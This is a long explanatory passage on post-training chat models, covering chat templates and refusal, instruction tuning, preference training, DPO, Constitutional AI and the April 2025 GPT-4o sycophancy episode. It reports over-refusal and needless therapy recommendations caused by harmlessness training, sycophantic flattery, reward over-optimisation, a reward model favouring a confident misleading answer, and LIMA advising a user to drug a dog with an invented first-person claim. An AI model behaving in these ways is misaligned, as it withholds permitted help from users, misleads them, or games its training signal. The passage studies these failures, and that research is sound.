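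Work on the models' internal activations, the numbers a network computes at each token, offers a possible explanation. According to *Minionese* (2026), Zhao and colleagues (2025, not the Zhao group that tested URIAL) found separate signals for harmfulness and refusal. The harmfulness signal appeared within the request, and the refusal signal appeared at the tokens after it, which in a chat model belong to the template. A model could therefore represent a request as harmful and still fail to refuse it.

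Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, used the same reliance as a defence. They studied the assistant header, the tokens that open the Assistant's turn. In 20,000 harmless and 10,000 harmful conversations, they paused each reply every 25 tokens, up to 500 tokens, and inserted the header again. They then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to tell harmful conversations from harmless ones using the activations at the header. The probe classified more than 99.5% of unseen conversations correctly. Probes on the last token of the reply itself did consistently worse in every model family tested. The word "assistant" often gave the clearest signal.

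With the header in its normal position, immediately after the request, however, harmful and harmless conversations were still hard to separate. The signal became clear only as the reply grew. Reinserting the header seems to make the model assess the conversation again, using part of the reply as evidence. The probe results don't establish whether it detects harmfulness, a tendency to refuse or some mixture, since either would separate the two kinds of conversation.

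The header also changed what the models wrote. Many models that refuse harmful requests at first rarely stop once a harmful reply is under way. Zhang and colleagues inserted the header at regular intervals, let the model write up to 20 tokens, and ended the reply if those tokens contained a refusal. This raised Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate in such cases from under 25% to over 95% without changing its parameters. The method worked less well on models with weaker safety training, such as a DeepSeek reasoning model, although the probe still detected harmful replies there almost every time.

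If refusals depend on the template, more training in the same format might weaken them. Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, tested this on small chat models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. They trained each one on harmless instructions to match the predictions of a larger model from its own family. After training with the chat template, Gemma gave harmful replies to 51.4% of the requests in the SORRY-Bench safety test, up from 16.0%. After training on the same data as plain text, it did so for 19.2%. Plain text did not always keep the increase small. On HarmBench, another collection of harmful requests, Llama's rate of harmful replies rose from 12.2% to 29.8% with plain text and to 39.8% with the template.

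The researchers then removed parts of the template during testing to see whether a particular part was responsible. The table shows the percentage of HarmBench requests that drew a harmful reply, as judged by another model. "Distilled" means the model was tested after training with the chat template.

| Model | Full template | No sequence or turn markers | No role tags | Request alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
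| Llama, original | 12.2 | 16.4 | 22.3 | 35.7 |
| Llama, distilled | 39.8 | 25.8 | 24.8 | 39.8 |
| Gemma, original | 11.6 | 15.7 | 17.8 | 14.5 |
| Gemma, distilled | 19.6 | 23.4 | 26.0 | 17.0 |
| Qwen, original | 17.7 | 32.4 | 48.8 | 32.1 |
| Qwen, distilled | 30.8 | 38.4 | 45.8 | 32.8 |

No single part of the template explains the loss of safety, because removing one never made the distilled models as safe as the originals in all three families. Without the sequence and turn markers, the distilled models remained less safe in every family. Without the role tags, the gap stayed about the same for Gemma, nearly closed for Llama and reversed for Qwen. Qwen's gap reversed because the original model became far less safe, not because the distilled one recovered. The original models provide better evidence that refusals depend on the format, since all three gave more harmful replies whenever any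 part of the template was missing.

Budathoki and colleagues suggest that repeated training on harmless conversations overwrites the association between the template and refusal. Their measurements of the models' activations fit this explanation. They calculated the direction that separates harmful from harmless requests and compared it before and after training. The similarity, where 1 means no change, was between 0.53 and 0.75 after training with the chat template and at least 0.97 after training with plain text.

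The template can't be the whole cause. When only the larger or only the smaller model used it, the rates of harmful replies from Llama and Gemma stayed within about 2.3 percentage points of the original rates. The researchers regard the smaller model's template as the main cause, but based on these figures, it probably matters more whether both models use the same format. That would also help explain why Llama became so much less safe on HarmBench when neither model used the template.

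## Instruction tuning on example answers

Instruction tuning teaches a model what to write within the format set by a chat template. Developers apply the template to requests paired with good answers and continue training the base model on the resulting text. Many papers call this supervised fine-tuning, or SFT.

### The masked loss

Instruction tuning uses the pretraining loss but counts only the Assistant's tokens. Let w₁, …, w_T be the tokens of a formatted conversation, and let the mask mₜ be 1 if token t belongs to an Assistant reply and 0 otherwise. The loss is

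L(θ) = − [ Σₜ mₜ × log p_θ(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁) ] / Σₜ mₜ

where θ stands for the model's parameters. Setting every mₜ to 1 gives the ordinary pretraining loss. The masked tokens stay in the context and still affect the predictions.

In the conversation where the user asks "What is 2 + 2?" and then "What about 9 / 2?", the second answer is now filled in as "9 / 2 = 4.5." The mask is 1 for both answers and the end marker after each. It is 0 for the system prompt, both questions and all the role labels, including the word "assistant" that opens each reply, because the software writes the labels.

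The model learns when to stop from the end markers in the training answers. Suppose an answer consists of the token "Paris" and an end marker, and the base model gives them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1. The loss is (0.69 + 2.30) / 2, or about 1.50, and most of it comes from the end marker. If training raises the probabilities to 0.95 and 0.9, the loss falls to about 0.08.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes two ways to train on longer conversations. Developers can train the model to predict every Assistant reply, as above, or only the last one. With the second method, they can still use the earlier replies by splitting the conversation into several examples, each ending with a different reply.

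Masking the instructions is standard but not always best. Shi (2025), in *Optimising Language Models for Downstream Tasks*, computed the loss on the instructions as well as the answers. This helped most when the instructions were long and the answers short, or when there were few examples. The models trained this way had a higher loss on the training answers but a lower one on unseen answers, which suggests that including the instructions reduced overfitting.

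Instruction tuning changes the parameters in much smaller steps than pretraining does. For OLMo 2, the peak learning rate was 3 × 10⁻⁴ in pretraining and 1 × 10⁻⁵ in instruction tuning. Behaviour still changes quickly. In an exercise in Lambert's book, the smallest OLMo 2 base model needs only a few hundred training steps to stop rambling and give concise answers that end properly.

### From task collections to conversations

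In 2021, two groups made the first large instruction datasets by rewriting many existing language datasets as instructions. These covered tasks such as translation and summarisation and contained hardly any conversation.

In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021), Wei, Bosma and colleagues at Google grouped 62 datasets into 12 sets of similar tasks. They wrote ten templates for each dataset, some of which reversed the task, for example by asking for a film review instead of a judgement of one. They then trained a 137-billion-parameter base model on the mixture and called the result FLAN.

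The researchers tested whether FLAN would follow instructions for kinds of tasks it had not been trained on. To test it on deciding whether one sentence follows from another, they trained a version without any datasets for that task or for paraphrasing, which was too similar. Without worked examples in the prompt, FLAN beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets, using the template that had done best in development. Adding more groups of tasks to training generally improved results on unseen ones. Tuning helped less when the task was already to finish a sentence, and FLAN beat its base model on only three of seven such datasets.

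Webson, Raffel and colleagues (2021), in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, asked the research community for templates instead. Thirty-six contributors helped build a collection of 2,073 templates for 177 datasets. The researchers used part of it to train T0, an 11-billion-parameter model. T0 matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 datasets from tasks it had not been trained on, although it was about 16 times smaller. Training on more templates per dataset also made the model less sensitive to the wording of a request.

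The two projects got different results for small models. Wei and colleagues found that tuning made models of 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at unseen tasks, and suggested that learning the training tasks had used up the models' capacity. T0 was only slightly larger and improved a great deal, though it had a different architecture. Developers now routinely tune much smaller models, so FLAN's result probably doesn't hold for small models in general.

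It is also unclear how much these models learned from the instructions themselves. In *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, Kung and Peng (2023) removed everything from the task definitions except the description of the permitted outputs. Models trained with the shortened definitions did about as well as those trained with the full ones. With little training data, the instruction-tuned model scored 43% on classification tasks, compared with 42.6% for a random baseline and 30% for the untuned model. Much of that gain may have come from learning which answers were allowed. Wei and colleagues found that training without instructions gave much worse results, but they had also removed the description of the outputs.

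OpenAI had already trained InstructGPT on the kinds of request its customers made, whereas most chatbot users don't ask for tasks such as classifying sentence pairs. For ChatGPT, human trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the AI assistant, and could consult suggestions written by a model (OpenAI, 2022). OpenAI converted the InstructGPT data into dialogue form and mixed it with the new conversations, but its announcement of ChatGPT didn't give the size of either part.

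Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues (2023), in *OpenAssistant Conversations*, worked with more than 13,500 volunteers to build a public dataset of this kind. The dataset consists of conversation trees. One volunteer writes an opening request, several others write alternative replies, and each reply can lead to several follow-up questions. Any path down the tree from the opening request is a conversation, usually with several authors. Other volunteers labelled the messages for quality and ranked the competing replies, so the dataset can also be used for preference training.

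The full collection has 161,443 messages in 35 languages, but most of its 66,497 trees consist of a single unanswered request. The 10,968 complete trees contain 92,365 messages, or about eight each. English and Spanish dominate, and a small number of volunteers wrote a significant share of the text. A model trained on it therefore learns to reply like a fairly narrow group of people who were following guidelines that asked for polite, concise and friendly replies.

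Newer datasets often combine these approaches. *PLLuM* (2025), which describes a family of Polish models, lists 77,574 training instructions. People wrote or adapted just under half, 43.6% came from existing task datasets, and language models generated the remaining 7.3%. In larger collections, models now write most of the answers.

### A documented recipe

The Allen Institute for AI published its full training data for Olmo 3. The data includes the 2.27 million examples used in the first stage of post-training for the 7-billion-parameter Think model, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. The table groups these examples by purpose, using the counts in the paper *Olmo 3*.

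| Type of request | Examples | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and science | 956,835 | 42.2% |
| Programming | 669,354 | 29.5% |
| Instructions with precise constraints | 358,915 | 15.8% |
| Multilingual requests | 98,597 | 4.3% |
| General chat | 89,854 | 4.0% |
| Safety | 89,642 | 4.0% |
| Tables and the model's identity | 5,271 | 0.2% |

General chat makes up only 4% of the examples, and 6,800 of its requests come from OpenAssistant. There are well under 2.27 million distinct requests, because many mathematics and programming problems appear up to 16 times with different solutions.

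Two other reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, wrote most of the answers. The developers ran test cases on much of the code and used programs to check whether replies met precise constraints. They also removed incomplete reasoning and excessive repetition. A model trained on another model's answers can learn to give that model's name as its own, so they removed mentions of other model developers. They used a further 290 examples to teach Olmo its identity.

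To choose the mixture, the developers started with 100,000 reasoning examples and added up to 100,000 from one other source at a time. Adding examples with precise instructions raised the score on a test of following such instructions from 35.7 to 70.4, but lowered a programming score from 35.4 to 25.0. Adding general chat requests raised the score on AlpacaEval, in which a language model judges replies to open-ended requests, from 19.0 to 38.5. Nearly every added source improved some scores and barely changed or lowered others, which is a good reason to use a broad mixture.

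### How few examples are enough

Much smaller datasets can produce a usable chat model. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained a 65-billion-parameter Llama base model on 1,000 examples. They took 750 from web forums and the how-to site wikiHow, wrote 200 themselves and adapted 50 from a task collection. They wanted varied requests but answers in a consistent style.

Human raters compared LIMA's replies to 300 requests with those of other models. They judged LIMA's replies at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases and Bard's in 58%. They also tended to prefer LIMA's replies to those of a model of the same size trained on Alpaca, a set of 52,000 examples generated by a language model. The researchers also checked 50 of LIMA's replies themselves and judged that 88% met the request and 50% were excellent.

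In further tests on a 7-billion-parameter model, filtering the answers for quality and style raised the average rating by half a point on a six-point scale. Varied questions from Stack Exchange worked better than wikiHow titles, which all ask how to do something. Using 16 times as many Stack Exchange examples brought no improvement. However, ChatGPT gave the ratings, and that test added only more examples of one kind, so it provides little evidence about adding new kinds of request.

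LIMA's original 1,000 training examples had only one turn each, and the model failed to follow the request within three exchanges in 6 of 10 test conversations. Adding 30 longer dialogues raised the share of excellent replies from 45.2% to 76.1% and cut failures from 15 in 42 turns to 1 in 46. The training data included 13 examples of refusals or partial refusals. LIMA responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive requests, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent.

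In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained two 7-billion-parameter base models on LIMA's answers without the requests, leaving the user's turn empty. On AlpacaEval, the Llama 2 model trained this way won 43.3% of comparisons against a normally tuned version, where 50% would mean equal quality. The untuned base model won 2.4%. For an older OLMo model, the figures were similar, at 43.7% and 4.7%. OLMo's developers had not deliberately included instruction data in its pretraining text, so such data is unlikely to explain these results.

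A model can learn to answer requests from answers alone if it already associates the two. The researchers checked this by comparing the probability of the right answer to a request with that of a good answer to a different request:

p(answer | request) > p(other answer | request)

This held for 80.4% of pairs in the Llama 2 base model and 77.4% after normal instruction tuning. The base model could match answers to requests about as well as the tuned one, but it gave still higher probabilities to text that wasn't an answer. Training on answers made answers more likely, and the model's existing association between requests and answers led it to a fitting one.

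Even training on answers to a single narrow task can have this effect. Hewitt and colleagues trained the models on one such task at a time and then gave them ordinary requests. The table shows the models' win rates against the normally tuned versions.

| Training data | Llama 2 | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| School mathematics | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
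| Python code | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |

The model trained on poems gave an ordinary prose explanation when asked how US states got their names. The one trained on mathematics also answered most requests normally, but tended to end with a number in the format of its training solutions. Only the model trained on chess failed, answering nearly everything with a list of moves. These win rates are far below 50%, so narrow training produces a model that answers requests but is not a good chat model. A developer who tunes a model for one task may therefore get a general chatbot without intending to, and should test its safety accordingly.

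Finally, the researchers left the Llama 2 base model's parameters alone and multiplied its next-token probabilities by those of a simple set of rules:

p(w | x) = p_base(w | x) × p_rules(w | x) / Z(x)

Here w is the next token, x is the text so far, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. The rules made stopping more likely as the reply grew, discouraged repetition and changed the probabilities of 15 words and symbols. For example, they made "I" and "We" less likely, because the base model often used these to begin a needless refusal. The win rate rose to 24.4%, and removing any one rule lowered it to between 10% and 16%.

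### Why developers still use millions

But current developers use far more data. *Turing LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports about 5.27 million examples, and *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026) about 3.16 million for a model with only 0.3 billion parameters. MNN-Pocket's developers sorted requests into 1,511 categories and used them to set quotas and decide what to generate.

The mixing experiments for Olmo 3 support using at least a wide range of this data, though common practice doesn't prove that all of it is necessary. These experiments also measured something different from the LIMA experiments. Like the URIAL prompt, a thousand examples can get a strong base model to answer in a helpful style. Solving competition mathematics, writing correct code and meeting several exact constraints at once are harder, and the base model may rarely do them unprompted. Lambert similarly says that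 small, focused datasets can be enough for plain chat, while large synthetic ones work best on most tasks. He suggests about a million requests as a basis for later training, with quickly diminishing returns beyond that.

### What example answers cannot teach

Training with the masked loss raises the probability of whatever answer is in the data, whether or not another answer would have been better. Suppose three-quarters of the trainers answer a certain request at length, the rest answer it briefly, and users prefer the brief version. The loss is lowest when the model writes the long version 75% of the time. A developer could remove the long answers from the data, but only after someone has compared the two kinds.

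The model also never receives a score for its own replies, because the training program only measures how well it predicts someone else's. As Zhou and colleagues continued training LIMA, it got worse at predicting unseen Stack Exchange answers, but its own replies improved. They therefore chose the final version by reading its replies to 50 development requests.

Imitation can also stop helping once a model is good enough. When the Olmo 3 developers continued to train an early 7-billion-parameter version on answers from the larger Qwen3 32B, its average score fell from 70.3 to 64.5. They also paired the same answers with worse ones from a very small model and trained Olmo to prefer the better of each pair, which raised the average to 72.9. The developers concluded that a model can still learn from the contrast between good and bad answers after imitating the good ones has stopped helping.

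A more basic problem, which OpenAI described in the ChatGPT announcement, is that supervised training misleads the model because "the ideal answer depends on what the model ...", not on what the human trainer knows. If a trainer correctly names the birthplace of an obscure poet, and the model learned nothing about that poet in pretraining, the example trains the model to give a confident answer it has no basis for. Enough such examples could teach it to invent birthplaces. If the trainer instead writes "I don't know" about something the model does know, the example trains it to withhold a correct answer. OpenAI reported that training ChatGPT to be more cautious made it decline questions it could answer.

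Replacing the human trainer with a stronger model doesn't remove the mismatch, because the stronger model has also learned things that the model in training has not. The developers of Turing LLM partly adapted their data to their own model. For selected requests, they generated ten answers with it, kept the incorrect ones and had a teacher model correct them. This focuses training on the model's mistakes, but it requires a way to tell which answers are wrong, and a corrected answer may still depend on a fact the model never learned.

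Answers written by people can also draw on experiences a model has not had. One user told LIMA they planned to secretly drug a neighbour's barking dog. The reply recommended Benadryl and began with a claim to have used it to quiet dogs before. Zhou and colleagues had filtered out first-person Stack Exchange answers, so the claim probably came from patterns learned in pretraining, which fine-tuning on 1,000 carefully chosen examples had not removed.

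## Preference training on pairs of replies

Preference training starts from replies the model has written. In the simplest case, the model writes two replies to the same conversation, and a judge picks the better one. The judge only has to recognise a good reply, which is often easier than writing one, and training can make the rejected reply less likely. RLHF uses these choices in two steps. Developers first train a reward model to score replies based on the judge's choices. They then use reinforcement learning to train the chat model to write replies that score well, with a penalty that keeps it close to its starting point.

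### From choices to scores

A reward model is usually a copy of the instruction-tuned model with a new final layer. It takes in a conversation and a reply, and outputs one number instead of next-token probabilities. Judges supply choices and no numbers, so developers need a formula that connects the two. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model. If two replies have the scores r₁ and r₂, the probability that a judge prefers the first is

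P(first wins) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(r₂ − r₁))

If two replies score 1.2 and 0.4, the predicted probability that a labeller prefers the first is 1 / (1 + exp(−0.8)), or about 69%. Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same result, because only the difference matters, so a score has no meaning on its own. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that the answers their labellers had written averaged zero.

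The loss for each comparison is −log P(the chosen reply wins). If the judge picks the reply that scored 1.2, the loss is 0.37. If the judge picks the other one, the loss is 1.17, and training narrows the gap between the two scores or reverses it. After training on many comparisons, the reward model can also score replies that nobody has judged.

The formula puts all replies on one scale of quality and treats disagreement as noise. If half the judges want short answers and the other half want long ones, both kinds get the same score, although no judge is indifferent between them. Disagreement is common in practice. Ouyang and colleagues' labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) reported in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that Anthropic researchers and their crowdworkers agreed only about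 63% of the time.

### Raising the score without drifting

Let x be the conversation so far, y a reply and r(x, y) its score. Let p₀ be the model at the start of this stage, usually the instruction-tuned one, and p the model in training. RLHF looks for the p that maximises

(average of r(x, y) over replies from p) − β × KL( p(y | x) ‖ p₀(y | x) )

The number β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. This penalty keeps the reward model's scores reliable and helps preserve some of the variety that preference training tends to reduce.

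This problem has an exact solution:

p*(y | x) = p₀(y | x) × exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

The formula multiplies each reply's starting probability by exp(reward/β), then divides by Z(x) so that the results add up to one. Suppose there are only two possible replies, with starting probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 and rewards of 0 and 1, and β is 0.5. The first reply gets a weight of 0.7 × exp(0) = 0.7, and the second gets 0.3 × exp(2) ≈ 2.22. Dividing each weight by their sum gives probabilities of 0.24 and 0.76. The table compares this solution with leaving the model alone and with always giving the better reply.

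| Probability of the second reply | Average reward | KL divergence | Reward minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 (unchanged) | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 0.76 (optimum) | 0.76 | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| 1.00 (always) | 1.00 | 1.20 | 0.40 |

With β at 2, the second reply would rise only to 0.41. With β at 0.1, it would rise above 0.999.

Because the solution multiplies the starting probabilities, a reply the starting model would never write stays at zero probability. A reply that starts at 0.1%, with the same reward advantage and a β of 0.5, rises only to about 0.7%. This is a good reason to do instruction tuning first, so that decent replies are fairly common when preference training begins.

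Nobody can calculate Z(x) for a real model, because it is a sum over every possible reply. Reinforcement learning approximates the solution by trial and error. The model writes replies to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the software subtracts the penalty. Training then makes the tokens of better-than-expected replies more likely and those of worse-than-expected replies less likely, and the cycle repeats. Ouyang and colleagues and Bai and colleagues both used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that limits how far each update can move the model. The reward usually covers a single reply, not the outcome of the whole conversation.

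The penalty can be very weak. Bai and colleagues set its coefficient, β, to 0.001. Divergences were typically below 100, so the penalty typically lowered the reward by less than 0.1, and they thought it might be unnecessary.

### Skipping the reward model

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to train on the comparisons directly. Their method, known as DPO, rearranges the exact solution to give the reward in terms of the model:

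r(x, y) = β log( p*(y | x) / p₀(y | x) ) + β log Z(x)

The last term is the one nobody can calculate, but it is the same for both replies to a conversation. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so the term cancels. Replacing p* with the model in training, and writing y_c for the chosen reply and y_r for the rejected one, gives the loss

L = −log σ( β log( p(y_c | x) / p₀(y_c | x) ) − β log( p(y_r | x) / p₀(y_r | x) ) )

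where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), the same function as before. In the two-reply example, the first term is 0.5 × log(0.76 / 0.3) ≈ 0.46 and the second is 0.5 × log(0.24 / 0.7) ≈ −0.54. The difference is 1, exactly the difference between the original rewards. The change in a chat model's probabilities since the start of training therefore amounts to a reward function, even though nobody trained a separate one.

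DPO needs no sampling during training. Each update raises the probability of the chosen reply and lowers that of the rejected one, with more weight on pairs that the current model ranks wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model's text could degenerate without this weighting. DPO matched or beat PPO in tests on sentiment, summaries and single-turn dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. Lambert dates DPO's wider success to late 2023, when developers found that it needed a lower learning rate.

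This simplicity has drawbacks. The loss depends only on the gap between the two replies' likelihoods, so it can fall while both become less likely. The pairs are also fixed in advance, so they resemble the model's replies less and less as it changes. By contrast, PPO uses scores for new replies that the model generates throughout training. Lambert writes that reinforcement learning has continued to come out ahead despite needing much more infrastructure, though he finds the advantage hard to quantify.

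### When comparisons beat examples

In the same 2021 paper as their 14-conversation prompt, Askell and colleagues tested when models learn more from comparisons than from good examples. They trained some language models to imitate the better item in each pair and others to score the better item above the worse one. They then compared how well each group could pick out good items it had not seen.

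Preference models did much better than imitation on three tasks with a ranked scale of quality: judging summaries, choosing the most sensible continuation of an event, and deciding which of two situations was more pleasant. On six pass/fail tasks, such as whether Python code passes its tests or an action is morally acceptable, the two methods did about equally well. An intuitive explanation is that imitation on ranked tasks must either use only the few best examples or copy many mediocre ones, while on pass/fail tasks it can copy any correct answer.

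The researchers acknowledged that the division is not clean. Code either passes its tests or fails them, but it can also be more or less well written. Their models had already seen a lot of Python, which made imitation a strong competitor. A similar experiment on mathematics had found a larger benefit from learning to tell right answers from wrong ones.

Ouyang and colleagues showed what comparisons could do for the replies themselves. InstructGPT's training had three stages:

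1. Labellers wrote example answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with such answers.
2. For about 33,000 prompts, labellers ranked between four and nine replies from the models. A ranking of nine replies contains 36 pairs. The researchers trained a reward model with 6 billion parameters on these pairs, partly because training a 175-billion-parameter one could be unstable.
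3. They used PPO on about 31,000 further prompts, with the reward model providing the scores.

In the best-known result, labellers preferred replies from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from GPT-3 with 175 billion. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. Both figures combine the effects of instruction tuning and preference training. Comparing the largest InstructGPT with the 175-billion-parameter model that had only instruction tuning better measures what preference training added, and InstructGPT won that comparison about 73% of the time.

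Most of the test prompts came from customers who were already using an earlier InstructGPT, which probably put GPT-3 at a disadvantage. The results changed little with prompts written for GPT-3, however. A separate group of labellers, who had produced no training data, had similar preferences to those who had. Reinforcement learning also lowered scores on several standard language tests, but mixing ordinary pretraining updates into that stage recovered most of the loss.

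### Helpfulness against harmlessness

InstructGPT's labellers put helpfulness first during training. Bai and colleagues also wanted their assistant to decline harmful requests, and they collected separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. Crowdworkers chatted with a model and chose between two replies at each turn, and the conversation continued from the reply they chose. For helpfulness, they asked for any kind of text-based help and picked the better reply. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke harmful replies and picked the more harmful one, which counted as the worse reply in training. The first round produced 44,000 helpfulness and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons, about four per conversation.

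A reward model trained mostly on helpfulness comparisons did much worse than chance on harmlessness comparisons, and the reverse was also true. A refusal tends to lose comparisons on helpfulness but win them on harmlessness, so a model that has learned only one aim ranks many replies in the wrong order for the other. Reward models trained on both sets could learn when each aim applied, and larger models did this better.

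At first, many of the chat models recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues concluded that they had trained too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness. A model can easily score well on harmful requests, because it only has to recognise and refuse them. The data collection made this worse. Workers always continued from the more harmful reply, so the later turns contained almost no examples of a good response to someone making harmful requests. The researchers had hoped for a "hostage negotiator", a model that explains its objection and perhaps talks the user out of the plan. They reduced the problem by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts, and advised others to have workers choose the best reply instead of the more harmful one.

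Bai and colleagues also found that updating the comparisons regularly helped. About once a week, they had workers choose between replies from newly trained models, added these choices to the data and trained again. To check that the benefit didn't come from having more data, they trained two models on equally large sets of comparisons. Workers clearly preferred the model whose data included choices between replies from the newer models.

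### Judges that work from written principles

Later that year, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, replaced the human harmlessness judgements with those of a language model. The judge worked from about ten written principles, which the researchers called a constitution. Their method had four steps:

1. A model trained only to be helpful answered requests designed to provoke harm, such as one for help with hacking into a neighbour's wifi.
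2. The same model criticised its answer according to a principle and rewrote it, often several times with different principles. The researchers then trained a pretrained model on the final versions.
3. The resulting model wrote two replies to each harmful request. A judge model received them as a multiple-choice question that asked which was better according to a principle.
4. The researchers combined these choices with human comparisons on helpfulness, trained a reward model on both, and used it for reinforcement learning.

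Crowdworkers found the resulting models less harmful than equally helpful models trained on human harmlessness labels. Part of this improvement may come from a clearer aim, since workers in the earlier project had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests, whereas those evaluating the new models were told to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless replies. People still provided the helpfulness comparisons and wrote the principles, which the researchers admitted they had chosen in a fairly ad hoc way.

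AI judges are now common, mainly because they are cheap. Lambert estimates that a human comparison costs a dollar or more and an AI judgement less than a cent. As a rule of thumb, he considers human data noisier but less biased than AI data. Collecting more comparisons reduces noise, but it doesn't remove a consistent bias, such as the tendency of language models to prefer their own replies to those of other models.

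A newer approach gives the judge a list of criteria, or rubric, for each prompt. In one of Lambert's examples, a museum curator asks for five obscure artefacts for an exhibition. The rubric requires exactly five, each from a different culture and period, and lists softer qualities such as engaging language. A rubric makes parts of an open-ended request almost checkable, but a model still has to decide whether the reply meets each criterion.

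### Combining judges with checks

For mathematics and programming, developers often use a program instead of a judge. It compares the final answer with a known one or runs the code against tests, and the result is the reward. Preference models had little advantage on such pass/fail tasks in Askell and colleagues' experiments.

Published recipes show a shift toward reinforcement learning. The Tülu 3 recipe, from late 2024, used about a million instruction examples and about a million preference pairs, followed by reinforcement learning on only about 10,000 prompts with checkable answers. The DeepSeek R1 recipe used reinforcement learning on reasoning problems near the start and continued until performance stopped improving. It then included training on about 800,000 selected examples and a final stage that combined checkable rewards with reward models for general preferences.

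By 2026, several developers were training separate specialist models and then combining their skills in one final model. The final model writes its own replies, and the specialists' predictions for each token guide its training. According to Lambert, Kimi K3 has nine such specialists, while DeepSeek V4 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra each have more than ten. GLM-5 went through three stages of reinforcement learning before this step.

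The companies behind ChatGPT and Claude publish much less. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) outlines how GPT-4o was trained, first with instruction tuning on answers from people and existing models, then with reinforcement learning on several reward signals. These cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether users like them, and whether they follow the Model Spec, OpenAI's description of how its models should behave. OpenAI wrote that the choice and weighting of these signals shape the final behaviour. The share of preference data that comes from people at the leading companies is unknown, but Lambert reports that the industry still regards human data as a major advantage.

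### What judges reward by mistake

A reward model learns whatever predicts the judges' choices, including features of a reply that have little to do with its quality. Judges tend to favour longer replies and ones that sound confident or agree with the user. Lambert considers problems with length and formatting easier to detect and correct. Sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or endorse their beliefs rather than tell the truth, is harder because it reflects human weaknesses that the judges' instructions often don't mention.

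Bai and colleagues found that their reward model sometimes preferred a misleading reply to an honest one. It picked the better reply in 86% of a set of test comparisons, but in three it strongly preferred the worse one. In each of the three, the better reply admitted ignorance, while the worse one was thorough, well written and misleading. In the worst case, the misleading reply explained US presidential elections but gave the total number of electors as 270, when it is 538. The researchers had written that reply themselves, and the reward model had been trained only on text written by models, so the example may overstate how often this happens. But the crowdworkers had a similar weakness. They often preferred replies with web links that didn't work, and the researchers hadn't expected them to do much fact-checking.

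Training can turn a slight bias in the judges into a strong tendency in the model. Suppose judges choose the longer of two otherwise equal replies 55% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the longer reply then scores about 0.2 higher. If the starting model writes each version half the time and β is 1, the optimal model writes the longer one 55% of the time, as often as the judges chose it. If β is 0.05, the odds of the longer reply increase by a factor of exp(4), or about 55, and the optimal model writes it 98% of the time.

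This is a form of over-optimisation, in which a model's score keeps rising after its replies have stopped getting better. To study it, Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. They used the first reward model to train the chat model and the second only to check the results. The two reward models gave similar scores for about the first 150,000 training samples, after which the first model's scores rose further and further above the second's. This kind of check finds errors peculiar to one reward model, but it can miss a preference for flattery that most judges share, because both halves of the data contain it.

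### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April 2025 in ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. The new version was noticeably sycophantic. In one widely reported exchange, which Lambert quotes, a user claimed to feel like "god" and a "prophet", and the model called this "incredibly powerful". OpenAI wrote that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By 27 April, the company had decided the behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the system prompt that night as a quick fix and began restoring the previous version the next day, which took about 24 hours.

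OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the behaviour to too much focus on short-term feedback. In a longer account on 2 May, OpenAI said the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that together these changes had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It also noted that user feedback can favour agreeable replies. The company called this an early assessment and gave no figures for each change's contribution.

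The explanation is plausible, since the person giving the thumbs-up is the one being flattered. Lambert mentions the related question of whether, for preference data in general, someone other than the prompt's writer should judge the replies.

OpenAI's tests missed the problem for a similar reason. A small group of users had tried the update and seemed to like it, but that trial measured much the same approval as the new reward did. The standard evaluations also looked good, but none of those OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the positive results from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

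The company said it would revise its training methods and system prompts to discourage sycophancy and give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. It also promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, block a release even when users liked the new version. The tests are probably the more dependable remedy, because a model can fail the tests even if users like it.

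## What differs between a base model and its chat version

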